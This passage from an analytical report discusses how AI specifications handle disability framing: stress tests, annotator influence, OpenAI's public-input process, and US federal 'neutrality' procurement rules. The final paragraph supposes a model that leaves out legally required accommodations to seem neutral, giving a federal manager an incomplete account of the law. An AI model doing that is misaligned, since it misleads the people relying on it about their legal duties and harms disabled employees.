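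When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and the judges found that both had broken the rule to "assume an objective point of view". Zhang and colleagues conclude that a neutral position may not exist in some moral conflicts. In another case, all five models refused to explain how to build a gun for self-defence, and the judges passed them all, though only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. Under a specification that asked only for helpful, respectful answers about disability, a reply that told the student about captions and one that didn't might likewise both pass.

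These gaps also matter during training. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that when principles conflict or are incomplete, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers have a lot of discretion. If the annotators all thought of deafness as a medical problem, they could teach the model that framing even if its specification never mentioned it.

Models wrote the requests in the stress test, so the rates don't show how often real users run into conflicts. The five models tested may disagree because they differ in size or training, not only because the text is unclear. Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is sound, because all five could make the same mistake.

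A developer could adapt the method to a framing rule by changing one fact at a time. The manager's request could have four versions, in which the job is desk work or roofing and the seizures have stopped or still happen. The advice should change with the work and the seizures, but stay the same if the manager only sounds more impatient. Judges should also answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply included a question about the tasks, mentioned adjustments or relied on the diagnosis alone. Judges can agree on these more easily than on whether a reply "treats disability appropriately". People with epilepsy could then review a sample, since a reply can do well on the narrow questions and still sound insulting.

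### What the public can contribute

Tests can show that a rule is unclear, but not whether it is the right rule. For that, a developer can ask the public, as OpenAI did. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each ranked answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices. Their rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

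OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the text. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. Some proposals only clarified wording that people already agreed with, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority. The public could therefore influence a disability clause more easily if it were written as a weak default than as a hard rule.

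The company compared two ways of drafting proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new text and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's responses and drafted the changes. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. A question like "Why is my life so hard?" might contain such a sign.

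This process suits widely shared preferences better than disputes about disability. OpenAI focused on views common across the whole group. About one person in six worldwide is disabled, so a preference held by every disabled participant and nobody else would look like a minority opinion. Participants had to be able to read English, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether they approved of the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledged that heavy automation could make the process less legitimate.

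A developer could recruit separate groups of Deaf signers, people who lost their hearing as adults and parents of deaf children, and publish where the groups disagreed. OpenAI suggests that future work could produce several defaults reflecting different perspectives. A Deaf user could then pick one instead of explaining their view in every conversation, but the company would still have to choose which one users start with, and many people never change a default.

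### The US order on ideological neutrality

Developers that sell to the American government are also constrained by President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), which limits federal agencies to buying language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's description of DEI mentions race and sex but not disability. The order doesn't apply to the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

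Under the order, developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The order also directs officials to let companies comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. *Defer to the user* fits the "prompted by" part of the exception fairly well, because the user supplies the framing. A developer that chose *adopt one* would be in a better position if it published its disability clause than if it trained the same preference into a model without telling anyone.

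The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. New contracts for language models had to include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. Agencies must request basic documents from the seller and can ask for more, including any instructions about how the model responds when information is "subject to individual interpretation". A clause on framing disability could be one of these instructions. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff about the requirements in a May acquisition letter.

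The order was still in force in late 2026, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, had softened the wording of its contracts. Its new clause became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops an earlier draft's ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon took a firmer line in a memo of 20 October, which called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplied contract templates, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

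Nobody has defined "ideological content" clearly enough to say how it applies to disability. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. An official might consider it ideological to say that society disables people but plain fact to say that deafness is a defect, although both claims contain a value judgement.

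Suppose a federal manager asks a model whether an employee with epilepsy can do the job, and the model brings up adjustments the manager didn't ask about. Federal agencies have a legal duty to accommodate disabled employees, so a model that left adjustments out to seem neutral would give an incomplete account of the law.
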